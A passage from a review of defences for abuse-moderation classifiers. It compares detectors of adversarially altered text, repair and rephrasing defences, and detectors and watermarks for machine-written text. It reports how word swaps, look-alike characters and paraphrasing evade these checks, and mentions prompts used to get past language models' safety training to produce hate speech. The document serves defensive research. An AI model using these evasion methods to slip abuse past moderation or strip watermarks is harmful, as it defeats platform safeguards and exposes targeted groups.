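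Even these detectors depend on assumptions about what attacks look like. Perplexity relies on altered text being improbable, RTD-Guard on a few words not fitting their context, and robust density on altered texts landing outside the usual clusters. An attack that breaks the assumption gets through, and retraining on new ordinary text would not help. Chai and colleagues make this objection to detecting altered text in general. They accept that detection works on misspellings and rare synonyms, but argue that common synonyms and rewritten sentences are harder to detect and that attackers can avoid the patterns a detector relies on.

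### Yoo and colleagues' benchmark

Yoo and colleagues built a shared test of these detectors from four attack programs, four datasets and two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. Two of the datasets contain film reviews, one restaurant reviews and one news, and none contains abuse. The attacks all swap words, but they differ in where the substitutes come from and how closely the altered text must match the original. The test covers 30 of the 32 possible combinations, because the strictest attack produced too few successes on the shorter film reviews.

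Robust density had the best AUC in 29 of the 30 cases. The table gives true positive rates for the BERT classifiers, with each detector's threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts. A detector that flagged texts at random would score 10%.

| Dataset (median length) | Source of substitutes | Perplexity | FGWS | Robust density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (161 words) | Similar word vectors | 48.7% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
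| | Thesaurus | 37.8% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| | Language model | 27.0% | 62.1% | 93.8% |
| | Similar word vectors, strict limits | 24.5% | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| News (44 words) | Similar word vectors | 75.7% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| | Thesaurus | 70.8% | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| | Language model | 31.2% | 64.3% | 96.6% |
| | Similar word vectors, strict limits | 32.8% | 63.8% | 98.2% |
| Restaurant reviews (152 words) | Similar word vectors | 40.2% | 84.6% | 97.9% |
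| | Thesaurus | 36.2% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| | Language model | 16.3% | 62.4% | 97.1% |
| | Similar word vectors, strict limits | 16.3% | 79.7% | 99.8% |
| Short film reviews (16 words) | Similar word vectors | 31.7% | 60.8% | 66.1% |
| | Thesaurus | 29.2% | 79.9% | 54.3% |
| | Language model | 22.2% | 34.7% | 48.0% |

(The paper's wording defines the true positive rate as precision, but its F1 scores show that the figures are recall.)

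Perplexity is too weak to use alone, especially against substitutes that a language model chose to fit the context. FGWS did best against thesaurus synonyms, which are often rare words. Its results are somewhat inflated because Yoo and colleagues chose its frequency cut-off using examples of the same attack they tested. Robust density was not tuned on attack examples and still did better in most cases.

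For moderation, the short film reviews are the most informative, because many posts are about that length. On these reviews, robust density missed between a third and a half of the altered texts with BERT, and between a quarter and a half with RoBERTa. When the changes were thesaurus synonyms, FGWS detected 80% of the altered texts with BERT, compared with 54% for robust density. The good results on long reviews are therefore weak evidence of how well detection works on posts of one or two sentences.

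Zhu and colleagues likewise tested RTD-Guard only on the three datasets with longer texts, where it caught 96–100% of altered texts at the same false positive rate. They report lower figures for robust density than Yoo and colleagues do, by as much as nine points for one attack on restaurant reviews. Some of RTD-Guard's lead may therefore come from differences in how the two teams ran the tests.

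The benchmark also leaves out attacks that failed to fool the classifier. When Yoo and colleagues added them, detection became much worse for the subtler attacks. This matters if the aim is to find everyone who tampers with text, but less so for moderation, because the classifier still catches a prohibited post when the alteration fails to fool it.

### Tests on abusive text

It isn't clear how much of this success would carry over to abuse detection. Robust density compares a post that passed the classifier with the cluster of harmless texts. On a social network, that cluster includes nearly everything people write about, so a single Gaussian may fit it poorly, whereas the equivalent cluster in film reviews is a fairly uniform group of favourable or unfavourable opinions.

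Among recent work, the only direct test on hate speech and toxic comments is in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), where a detector prompted GPT-4o to judge whether a text had been altered. It missed 95–99% of altered texts from two attacks and flagged 21–32% of unaltered ones, so it was more likely to flag an unaltered text than an altered one. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and the detectors above use a different method from prompting a general chatbot, so this result doesn't show how either would perform.

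Real evasion also differs from the synonym swaps in the benchmark. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined toxic posts in online communities for otome games, a genre of romance game. On the Chinese network Weibo, nearly 40% of toxic passages were disguised in some way. Slang and memes specific to the community accounted for 26% of all toxic passages, and substitutions based on sound or appearance for only 5%.

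Slang of this kind causes problems for several detectors. FGWS may find no synonym for a new term. A language model that has seen the slang often may not assign it a low probability, while one that hasn't may flag innocent uses by members of the community. Missing such posts could also be harmful, since disguised toxic posts drew 27 comments on average and openly toxic ones drew eight. The paper recommends a list of community terms, updated weekly with a language model's help and checked by people. That would make the defence reactive again, although weekly updates may be fast enough for slang.

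### What to do with a flagged post

Yoo and colleagues suggest discarding flagged texts in some applications. A company that uses a classifier to summarise thousands of customer reviews can ignore suspicious ones without harming anyone, because it wants to know what real customers think. But a platform that discarded flagged posts would remove one in ten unaltered posts at the benchmark's false positive rate.

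Holding a flagged post for review is safer. In the arrangement Rusert describes, the classifier runs first and rejects posts it recognises as prohibited. The detector then checks only the posts that passed, which saves computation, and a human moderator sees each flagged post with both verdicts. But moderators have to read every false alarm, and Rusert shows that users can provoke false alarms on purpose, which wastes moderators' time and may lead them to distrust the detector.

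How useful a flag is to a moderator depends on the detector. If a post has passed the classifier, FGWS flags it only when replacing its rare words with common synonyms lowers the classifier's confidence that it is harmless. Such a flag is some evidence that the post is abusive as well as altered. RTD-Guard's flags are slightly weaker evidence of abuse, because a large rise in confidence also triggers them. High perplexity or low density shows only that a post is unusual, so a moderator using these measures would probably see more harmless posts with spelling mistakes or odd topics.

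Yoo and colleagues note that ordinary and altered texts could go through separate processes. An operator could, for example, send flagged posts to an adversarially trained classifier and all others to the original one. Ordinary posts would then mostly avoid the loss of accuracy that adversarial training sometimes causes, but the training would not help with altered posts that the detector missed.

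The operator's remaining option is to repair the text. DISP sends each flagged token to a second model, which predicts a replacement from the surrounding words, and the original classifier then scores the repaired post. A false alarm does less damage when the operator repairs the post than when they discard it, because the classifier usually gives an innocent post the same label after a few words change.

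## Restoring or rephrasing text before it is classified

When an operator repairs a post, the classifier receives the repaired version, while users still see what the writer typed. The classifier usually stays unchanged, and one repair step can serve several classifiers. Repairs range from correcting single words to rewriting the whole post. Word correction works well against the kinds of misspelling it was designed for. Rewriting can undo more kinds of alteration, but it needs much more computation and only helps if the new version is still recognisably abusive.

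### Correcting misspellings

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a word recogniser in front of a BERT classifier for film reviews. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, and uses the sentence to predict the intended word. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change this representation, so such misspellings have no effect.

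The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It can pass any other word on unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or use a second recogniser trained on more text. The table compares these options against an attacker who searches for the most damaging one or two character edits.

| Defence | Words misrecognised | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
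|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word for unknown words | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Sensitivity measures how many different inputs an attacker can still produce. If 20 misspellings of a word reach the classifier as three different words, the sensitivity is 3/20, or 15%. The version that used the neutral word made the most recognition errors but gave the best protection, because it left the attacker the fewest options.

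Replacing unknown words with a neutral word did more harm in a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names. In moderation, the same error could delete the name of the group that a post attacks. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pairs and gave almost as much protection.

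These results are for a known attack. Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser on the same four kinds of edit that the attacker used, and the attacker never changed the first or last letter of a word.

### A denoising autoencoder for toxic comments

A spelling checker can miss a disguise that is itself a correctly spelled word, such as an ordinary word standing in for a similar-looking swear word. Only the rest of the sentence shows which word the writer meant. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, therefore trained a model to recover words from their characters and context. They altered 70% of the words in a large collection of text, hid some words completely, and trained the model to predict the originals.

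This model, a contextual denoising autoencoder, passes its internal vectors to a classifier trained to use them, rather than outputting a corrected post. It therefore replaces part of the classifier. To train it, developers need to know what kinds of character change to expect, but not which words an attacker will disguise.

Kurita and colleagues compared the system with BERT on Wikipedia comments, and also trained both on altered comments. One attack changed characters in toxic words, and the other diluted the comment by repeating harmless words from it.

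| System | Trained on the same alteration | Changed characters: AUC | Changed characters: recall | Added harmless words: AUC | Added harmless words: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 0.911 | 0.608 | 0.970 | 0.882 |
| BERT | Yes | 0.922 | 0.697 | 0.971 | 0.904 |
| Autoencoder | No | 0.925 | 0.642 | 0.965 | 0.810 |
| Autoencoder | Yes | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.970 | 0.882 |

Training BERT on altered comments raised recall on comments with changed characters more than switching to the autoencoder did. But BERT's F1 fell from 0.600 to 0.588, which implies that its precision fell from about 59% to 51%. Much of the extra recall therefore came from flagging more comments of every kind. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is slightly higher for the autoencoder, even when its classifier was not trained on altered comments.

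The autoencoder did worse than BERT when harmless words were added, probably because there was no disguised word to recover. Averaging the two systems' scores, with both trained on altered comments, gave a recall of 0.799 against the combined attacks, compared with 0.765 for BERT alone. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.942 and 0.940.

### Repairing only the flagged posts

Repairing every post risks damaging ordinary ones. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) avoids some of this damage by repairing only the posts that a detector flags. The system corrects the spelling of a flagged text and then changes it at random, for example by replacing a quarter of its words with synonyms or translating it into another language and back. Altered texts tend to lie just across the classifier's decision boundary, so a random change often moves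 them back. A single random change restored the correct label for more than half of the altered texts. Wang and colleagues also train the classifier on randomly changed texts, so this defence also modifies the classifier.

If the detector misses an altered text, the classifier receives it unrepaired. On short film reviews, detectors that were each trained for one attack missed 25% of the texts altered by one word-swapping program and 29% of those altered by another. A general detector trained on four attack programs usually did better, and it also worked on three programs it had not been trained on.

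Random changes can also alter the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a film from India becomes a film from China. This doesn't affect whether a review is favourable, but in hate speech detection the label can depend on which group is named, as it did in Vidgen and colleagues' label-reversing edits.

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a method that needs no detector. The method makes several copies of a text, hides random words in each, and has BERT fill the gaps. Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, report success with a similar method against both character and word changes. But hiding words at random often misses some of the changed ones. If each copy hides 30% of the words and the attacker changed two, both are hidden in only about 9% of copies. The hidden word may also be the insult itself, and BERT may replace it with something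 harmless.

Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, argue that earlier reconstruction methods struggle to restore a text's meaning. When their detector flags a text as altered and mislabelled, they use an attack program to repair it. Moderation often uses only two labels, so if the detector wrongly flagged an innocent post, the repair could push it towards "prohibited".

### Repair by a language model

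A language model can rewrite the whole text without first locating the altered words. *Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to repair news stories and film reviews that a word-swapping program had altered. Repair raised BERT's accuracy on the news stories from 19.4% to 81.3%.

However, the main prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct label and told it to write a sentence that the classifier would assign to that label. A platform that knew the correct label would not need a classifier. Accuracy was 78% without that instruction, and Moraffah and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works when the label is unknown. Accuracy was only 52.7% with a plain request for a paraphrase. In moderation, even telling the model that the current label is wrong would reveal the correct one, because the alternative to "harmless" is "prohibited".

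GPT-3.5's repairs were uneven. In one story, it kept the strange words that the attack had substituted for "fraud squad chief". In another, it attributed falling prices to a rise in energy costs, although in the original that rise had reversed. The classifier still identified both topics correctly. Errors like these can matter more when the task is to detect insults rather than topics, since an insult may depend on a single word.

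The attack program also targeted only the undefended classifier, so an attacker who could test posts against the whole system might evade it more often. Moraffah and colleagues report accuracy on unaltered texts only for the classifier without the repair step, so their results don't show how often that step would cause an ordinary post to be misclassified.

### Averaging over several rephrasings

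A single repair can go wrong, so Chai and colleagues generate several and keep the original text as well. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes N rephrasings of the post. The prompt warns that the post may contain misspellings, substituted synonyms or rewritten sentences, and asks the model to preserve its meaning.
2. The classifier scores the post and all the rephrasings, which gives the scores p₀, p₁, …, p_N.
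3. The system averages the scores and flags the post if the mean exceeds a threshold ε:

p̄ = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) / (N + 1)

If an altered post scores 0.10 and four rephrasings score 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90, the mean of the five scores is 0.65, so the system flags the post at a threshold of 0.50. In Chai and colleagues' tests, this method cut the success rate of the most effective attack on a BERT rumour classifier from 75% to 32%.

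Averaging also changes the scores of unaltered posts. If the rephrasings of the insult that scored 0.97 in the first section get the same four scores, the mean is 0.82, below the automatic-removal threshold of 0.95 used there. The system would then send the post to a reviewer instead of deleting it immediately. An operator would therefore need to choose new thresholds for the averaged scores.

The method relies on two assumptions, which Chai and colleagues call invariances because they expect them to hold for every attack. The first is that the altered post means the same as the original, so a faithful rephrasing of one is also a rephrasing of the other. The second is that the classifier caught the original and generally performs well, so it should recognise most other versions with the same meaning. The method might work against new attacks because neither assumption depends on a particular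 kind of alteration.

### The lower bound and its limits

Chai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of a correct decision. Treat each score as a random draw with mean μ and variance σ², and let δ = |μ − ε| be the distance from the mean to the threshold. If the draws are independent, the average of N + 1 scores has variance σ² / (N + 1). When μ is on the correct side of the threshold, the decision can be wrong only if the average misses μ by at least δ. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often that happens, which gives

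P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1)δ²]

With μ = 0.75, ε = 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the bound is 36% for a single text, 87% with four rephrasings and 94% with nine.

The bound is optimistic because it assumes that the altered post has the same expected score as its rephrasings, even though the attacker chose that post for its low score. A more cautious calculation sets the altered post's score to zero. With a threshold of 0.50, the system then flags the post only if the rephrasings average more than 0.625 when there are four of them, or more than 0.75 when there are two.

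The independence of the scores is also doubtful, because one language model writes all the rephrasings from the same altered text and may repeat the same misleading word in each. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, the example's bound for four rephrasings drops from 87% to 62%, and more rephrasings cannot raise it above 68%.

Chai and colleagues' full system combines the scores of five classifiers in a weighted average. It starts by giving less weight to a text if the classifiers disagree about it, and less weight to a classifier if its scores vary a lot between rephrasings. A neural network then adjusts the weights. The starting weights help if an alteration fools only some of the classifiers. If it fools all five, they agree on the wrong answer and the altered text gets a high starting weight. This can happen. In a study that Chai and colleagues cite, texts designed to fool one type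 of classifier also fooled a BERT classifier 90% of the time.

### Refusals and softened abuse

The first assumption fails if the language model doesn't preserve the abuse. Many advanced models restrict their responses to harmful content, so Chai and colleagues used an open LLaMA model. If the system scores a refusal as a rephrasing, it can miss an abusive post. In the example, if the model refuses to write two of the four versions and the refusals score 0.05 each, the mean falls from 0.65 to 0.34 and the post stays up. An operator can discard refusals, but that leaves fewer scores to average.

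Softened abuse is harder to notice because the output looks like a normal paraphrase. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence of this problem. Its method averages a classifier's scores over a text and four rewrites, mainly to help with unfamiliar data rather than deliberate evasion. On three unfamiliar toxicity datasets, paraphrasing raised BERT's average accuracy from 53.9% to 64.7%. A variant in which the rewrites imitated BERT's training data raised it to 61.1%, but helped only with non-toxic texts, possibly because rewriting made texts milder, which corrects false alarms but does not help catch abuse.

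### Abuse that the classifier never recognised

The second assumption fails for abuse that the classifier would have missed anyway. The annotators who attacked classifiers by hand often wrote new messages with implied abuse, so there was no earlier version that the classifier had caught. If the rephrasings keep the abuse implied, they will probably score low too. If their expected score is 0.35, for example, adding more rephrasings brings the average closer to 0.35, and the system misses the abuse more consistently.

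A language model might make the implied insult explicit, but a model that can do this could also classify the post directly. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the rewriting model was 71.8% accurate when it classified the unfamiliar toxicity data itself, better than BERT with paraphrases. But on data like BERT's training set, its accuracy was only 76.3%, against 90.6% for BERT with paraphrases. An operator may therefore do best to use a small classifier like BERT for familiar kinds of post and the language model for the rest.

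### Dialect and reclaimed words

Repairing text can also make an innocent post look abusive. A word recogniser trained on standard English may treat a dialect word as a misspelling and replace it with a more common word that means something else. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves in a friendly way, which the surrounding slang may make clear. A rewrite in standard English could keep the slur but remove the slang. It could also replace the slur with a neutral term, which would make the innocent post less likely to be flagged but would hide abuse if the model did the same to hostile uses.

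Chai and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not consider fairness. It would be useful to run ordinary posts in several dialects through the repair step and count how many change classification from harmless to prohibited. Averaging should limit the damage from one bad rewrite, but not from a model that makes the same mistake every time.

### Computing cost

Chai and colleagues describe their system's computing needs as practical for real-world use. With four rephrasings and five classifiers, each post requires generating four new texts and running 25 classifications. Generating the texts probably takes more computation than classifying them. O'Brien and colleagues' rewriting model has seven billion parameters, compared with about 110 million for the standard BERT model, and they list extra computation and delay as drawbacks of the method.

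O'Brien and colleagues' gains levelled off after two rewrites, whereas Chai and colleagues found that further rephrasings kept helping against attacks. O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting only the texts about which BERT was uncertain. This reduced the number of texts to rewrite by 58% on average across three tasks, and by about a third for toxicity, while keeping much of the gain in accuracy. But this is risky when users are trying to evade the classifier, because an altered post that scores 0.10 looks confidently classified as harmless, so the system might never rewrite it.

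## Detectors of machine-generated text

Some researchers want to detect machine-written posts because of their volume and because classifiers trained on human writing may misjudge them. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes bots that used GPT-4chan, a model trained on the message board 4chan, to publish 15,000 posts in one day, about a tenth of all posts on the site. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote or helped to write about 35% of new websites published by mid-2025.

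The evidence for using these detectors in moderation is weak. Moderation classifiers usually handle machine-written abuse at least as well as abuse written by people, and detectors miss much machine-written text when set to keep false positives rare.

### Classifiers on machine-written abuse

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel et al., 2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, half from toxic examples and half from harmless ones. About 98% contain no profanity or slurs. Two existing toxicity classifiers, HateBERT and a RoBERTa model, had an AUC of only 0.57 on a human-checked sample, little better than guessing. They also had AUCs of only 0.47–0.65 on three datasets of implied abuse written by people, so the main difficulty was evidently that the abuse was implied rather than that a machine wrote it.

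The sample was also harder than ordinary machine text because some statements came from a method that steered GPT-3 towards sentences HateBERT would misclassify. In a separate comparison, HateBERT misclassified 26.4% of steered sentences and 16.8% of unsteered ones. Steering also made the abuse milder. When GPT-3 was given toxic examples, annotators rated its sentences 3.75 out of 5 for toxicity on average without steering and 2.97 with it.

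Training on ToxiGen raised the AUC on ToxiGen's test sample to 0.96 for HateBERT and 0.93 for RoBERTa, and both models improved on all three human-written datasets. An operator can therefore add machine-written abuse to the classifier's training data without needing to know whether a person or a machine wrote each post.

Shen and colleagues tested the supposed gap more directly. They asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups, sometimes with prompts designed to get past the models' safety training. People labelled the 7,838 usable answers. The table gives each classifier's macro F1 on text from each language model and on human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

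| Source of the text | Perspective (Google) | Moderation (OpenAI) | Detoxify, original | Detoxify, unbiased | LFTW | TweetHate | HSBERT | BERT-HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.782 | 0.700 | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.710 | 0.824 | 0.606 | 0.613 |
| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.835 | 0.784 | 0.892 | 0.949 | 0.880 | 0.828 |
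| Baichuan2 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.917 | 0.885 | 0.849 |
| Dolly2 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.747 | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.676 |
| OPT | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.706 | 0.687 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| People | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.543 | 0.660 | 0.742 | 0.548 | 0.558 |

(LFTW is the classifier from Vidgen and colleagues' project with human attackers.)

In 46 of the 48 comparisons, the classifier did better on machine text than on human text. Classifiers were weakest on text from GPT-4, and Shen and colleagues conclude that they lose effectiveness on newer models. But much of this weakness came from flagging harmless answers as harmful. GPT-4 used profanity for emphasis in 53% of its harmless answers, against 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless answers fell from 81.5% with GPT-3.5 to 46.3% with GPT-4.

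*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study and mostly confirmed its results. Human text again got the lowest score from six of the eight classifiers tried on it. The greatest change was in the generators. The current version of GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hate speech, while a small open model from Mistral produced 1,253 hateful answers out of 1,836. GPT-5-mini labelled the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 900. Someone who wants abuse in bulk will probably use an open model, which matters for the detection methods discussed below that need help from the company running the generator.

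Machine-written abuse is much harder to catch once someone alters it. Shen and colleagues ran attack programs on 120 hateful texts that three classifiers had caught, and the best word-swapping program got about 97% of them through. But Becker and colleagues found that six of the 120 had passed one of the classifiers before any alteration. On a new random sample, attacks succeeded about six percentage points less often, but still most of the time. A detector of machine text could help if it still identified the altered posts as machine-written.

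### Trained detectors and likelihood tests

The simplest detector is a classifier trained on texts labelled "human" or "machine". It needs examples from the generators it should recognise, so it may need retraining when a new model appears. RADAR, which Hu, Chen and Ho introduced in 2023, trains the detector against a paraphrasing model. The paraphraser learns to rewrite machine text so that the detector classifies it as human, the detector trains on these rewrites together with human text, and training alternates between the two. Some developers of guard models use the same kind of adversarial training.

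Likelihood tests need no machine-written examples. They rely on the fact that a language model mostly chooses words that it considers probable. *DetectGPT* (2023) compares a text x with slightly reworded versions x̃, which another model produces:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

One test compares the log probability that the suspected generator assigns to a text with the average it assigns to reworded versions of that text. Rewording usually makes the generator's own text less probable, but it can make human text either more or less probable. If a text has a log probability of −100 and its reworded versions average −112, the drop of 12 suggests that a machine wrote the text. If a human text has −130 and its versions average −131, the drop is only 1. The test reached an AUC of 0.95 on fake news stories generated by a model with 20 billion parameters. It works best with the generator's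 own probabilities, which a platform can get only for open models or with the provider's help, and it needs roughly a paragraph of text.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, avoid the need for the generator by using two related open models, M₁ and M₂:

B(x) = log PPL(x; M₁) / log X-PPL(x; M₁, M₂)

The numerator is the log perplexity of the text under M₁. The denominator, the log cross-perplexity, measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other at each point in the text. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

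Binoculars divides perplexity by cross-perplexity to correct for unusual subjects. GPT-4's description of a capybara who studies astrophysics had a log perplexity of 2.20, well above the average even for human text, so a test based on perplexity alone would have attributed it to a person. But the subject also made the two models' predictions diverge, so the ratio was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly classified the text as machine-written.

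Perplexity-based tests for machine-generated text flag text with low perplexity, whereas detectors of alteration flag text with high perplexity. Disguising a machine-written post can raise its perplexity and so make it look more human to these tests.

### Watermarks and provider logs

A provider can also make its text easier to recognise by watermarking it. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examines a watermark in which a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division after each token. The model favours green tokens as it writes, and a detector uses the rule to count them.

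If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of T tokens has about T/2 green ones, and the number G in a given text can be tested with

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A 200-token text with 140 green tokens gives z = 5.7, a score that fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would reach by chance. A 20-token post with the same proportion of green tokens, 14, gives only z = 1.8, and about one in 17 ordinary posts would have at least 14.

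In retrieval-based detection, the provider stores everything its model writes, and the detector searches the store for a passage with a similar meaning to the text being checked. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that storing users' conversations could cause serious privacy problems. They also say that watermarking has to cover all the major generators, because otherwise an abuser can use one without a watermark. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can avoid both retrieval and watermarking.

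| Method | Machine-written examples | What the platform needs from the generator or its provider | Text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | From the generators it should recognise | Nothing | Similar to its training texts |
| DetectGPT | None | The generator's probabilities | About a paragraph |
| Binoculars | None | Nothing | Works better on longer texts |
| Watermark | None | A watermark in every major model, and a way to check for it | Preferably hundreds of tokens |
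| Retrieval | None | Stored outputs and permission to search them | Long enough to be distinctive |

Short text is a problem for all of these detectors. ToxiGen statements average 90 characters, or fewer than 20 words, whereas Sadasivan and colleagues tested passages of about 300 tokens.

### Unfamiliar generators and subjects

Detectors can be almost perfect on text that resembles their training data. In the competition described in *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the best entry separated human from machine text with an F1 of 1.0000, and four others scored above 0.99. Identifying the generator was harder, with a best score of 0.9531. However, all the human texts came from the New York Times, and the same six generators supplied the machine text for training and testing. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a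 social network, where it would encounter other generators and other kinds of writing.

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 ready-made detectors on eight kinds of text from 11 generators, including news, recipes and Reddit posts. The table shows how much unaltered machine text six of the detectors caught when their thresholds were set to flag 5% of human texts. GPTZero and Originality are commercial products.

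| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral | Mistral, chat version | MPT | All 11 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| RADAR | 64.7% | 82.1% | 76.0% | 54.1% | 83.6% | 58.0% | 70.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 96.1% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 73.6% |
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 91.7% | 45.2% | 79.6% |
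| GPTZero | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 95.6% | 24.8% | 66.5% |
| Originality | 99.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 95.5% | 58.1% | 85.0% |

The RoBERTa detector recognised nearly all text from the generator it had trained on, but only a third of GPT-4's. Most detectors were much better at recognising text from models trained for chat than text from the base versions of Mistral and MPT. This is a problem for moderation because base models have usually had less training to refuse abusive requests.

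Detection also depends on the generator's settings. On news stories, Binoculars detected 100% of GPT-4's text under one setting, but only 0.1% of Mistral's under another setting that makes text more varied. RADAR's lowest detection rate on news was 40.3%. It was less accurate than Binoculars overall, but its results varied less.

Newer tests give similar results. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports average AUCs of 0.80–0.84 for Binoculars and 0.73–0.79 for RADAR on text from GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A RoBERTa detector scored 0.31 on Gemini, so it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than Gemini's. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a test on 32,000 scientific papers, stories, news items and Yelp reviews, in which DetectGPT had the highest AUC, 0.742. Which detector performed best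 varied with the kind of text. Providers have since replaced most of the generators in all these tests, so the figures may not hold for text from current models.

### Strict thresholds and rewritten text

A platform that flagged 5% of human posts as machine-generated would wrongly accuse a very large number of people. Dugan and colleagues found that few detectors could work at all at false positive rates below 1%. Hans and colleagues, by contrast, report that the detector Binoculars identified over 90% of the news stories, fiction and student essays generated by ChatGPT at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

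Cui and colleagues tested a wider range of text at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, using RAID's generators, settings and attacks. They set each threshold on 3,000 human texts and counted false flags on another 7,521. The table gives results for six of their 18 detectors. "Disguised" texts contain look-alike letters or invisible characters.

| Detector | All machine text detected | Disguised text detected | Human texts flagged |
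|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 41.3% | 3.1% | 7 |
| Binoculars, characters cleaned first | 50.5% | 59.2% | 7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 62.2% | 21 |
| RADAR | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 82.8% | 99.0% | 7 |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 62.2% | 8 |

Although RADAR was trained against a paraphraser, it detected only two of 600 texts at this threshold. Binoculars detected 75.5% of unaltered machine text but almost none of the text disguised with odd characters, because these characters break words into many more tokens and raise the ratio it computes into the human range. Replacing them with ordinary characters restores most of the lost detection, but it can't help when the words themselves change. Even with this cleaning, Binoculars detected 45.9% of paraphrased texts and 14.5% of texts with swapped synonyms, though each figure is based on only about 50 texts.

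NormDetect, Cui and colleagues' own method, cleans the text, calculates the Binoculars score and combines it with the output of a small classifier for each section of the site, such as reviews or recipes. They recommend it over DeBERTa, which detected far more, because they can't show that DeBERTa's false positive rate is at most 1% in every section. Their upper limit of 1.20% for DeBERTa is what two flagged reviews out of 521 would give, so this is a weak reason to reject it. A better reason is that a fine-tuned detector's lead may come from familiar generators and attacks, as in the Counter Turing Test, although NormDetect's small classifiers also trained on the generators and attacks used in the test.

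Updating the scoring models does not necessarily help. When a pair from Google's newer Gemma 4 family replaced the original pair from 2023, Binoculars detected only 0.7% of machine text, or 1.3% with cleaning.

Repeated paraphrasing weakened every detection method that Sadasivan and colleagues tested. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection of watermarked text fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, and detection by OpenAI's RoBERTa detector fell from 100% to 60%. The accuracy of retrieval-based detection dropped from 100% to below 60%. DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, which means it usually scored the paraphrases as more human than real human writing. People rated about 70% of the paraphrases highly for preserving the content. Paraphrasing can also remove what makes a text abusive. Becker and colleagues checked ten paraphrases that had evaded Perspective and found that five no longer targeted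 the same group and four were no longer hateful.

### A limit on any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on every possible detector, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

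A detector flags some set of texts, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and capping the true positive rate at 1, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

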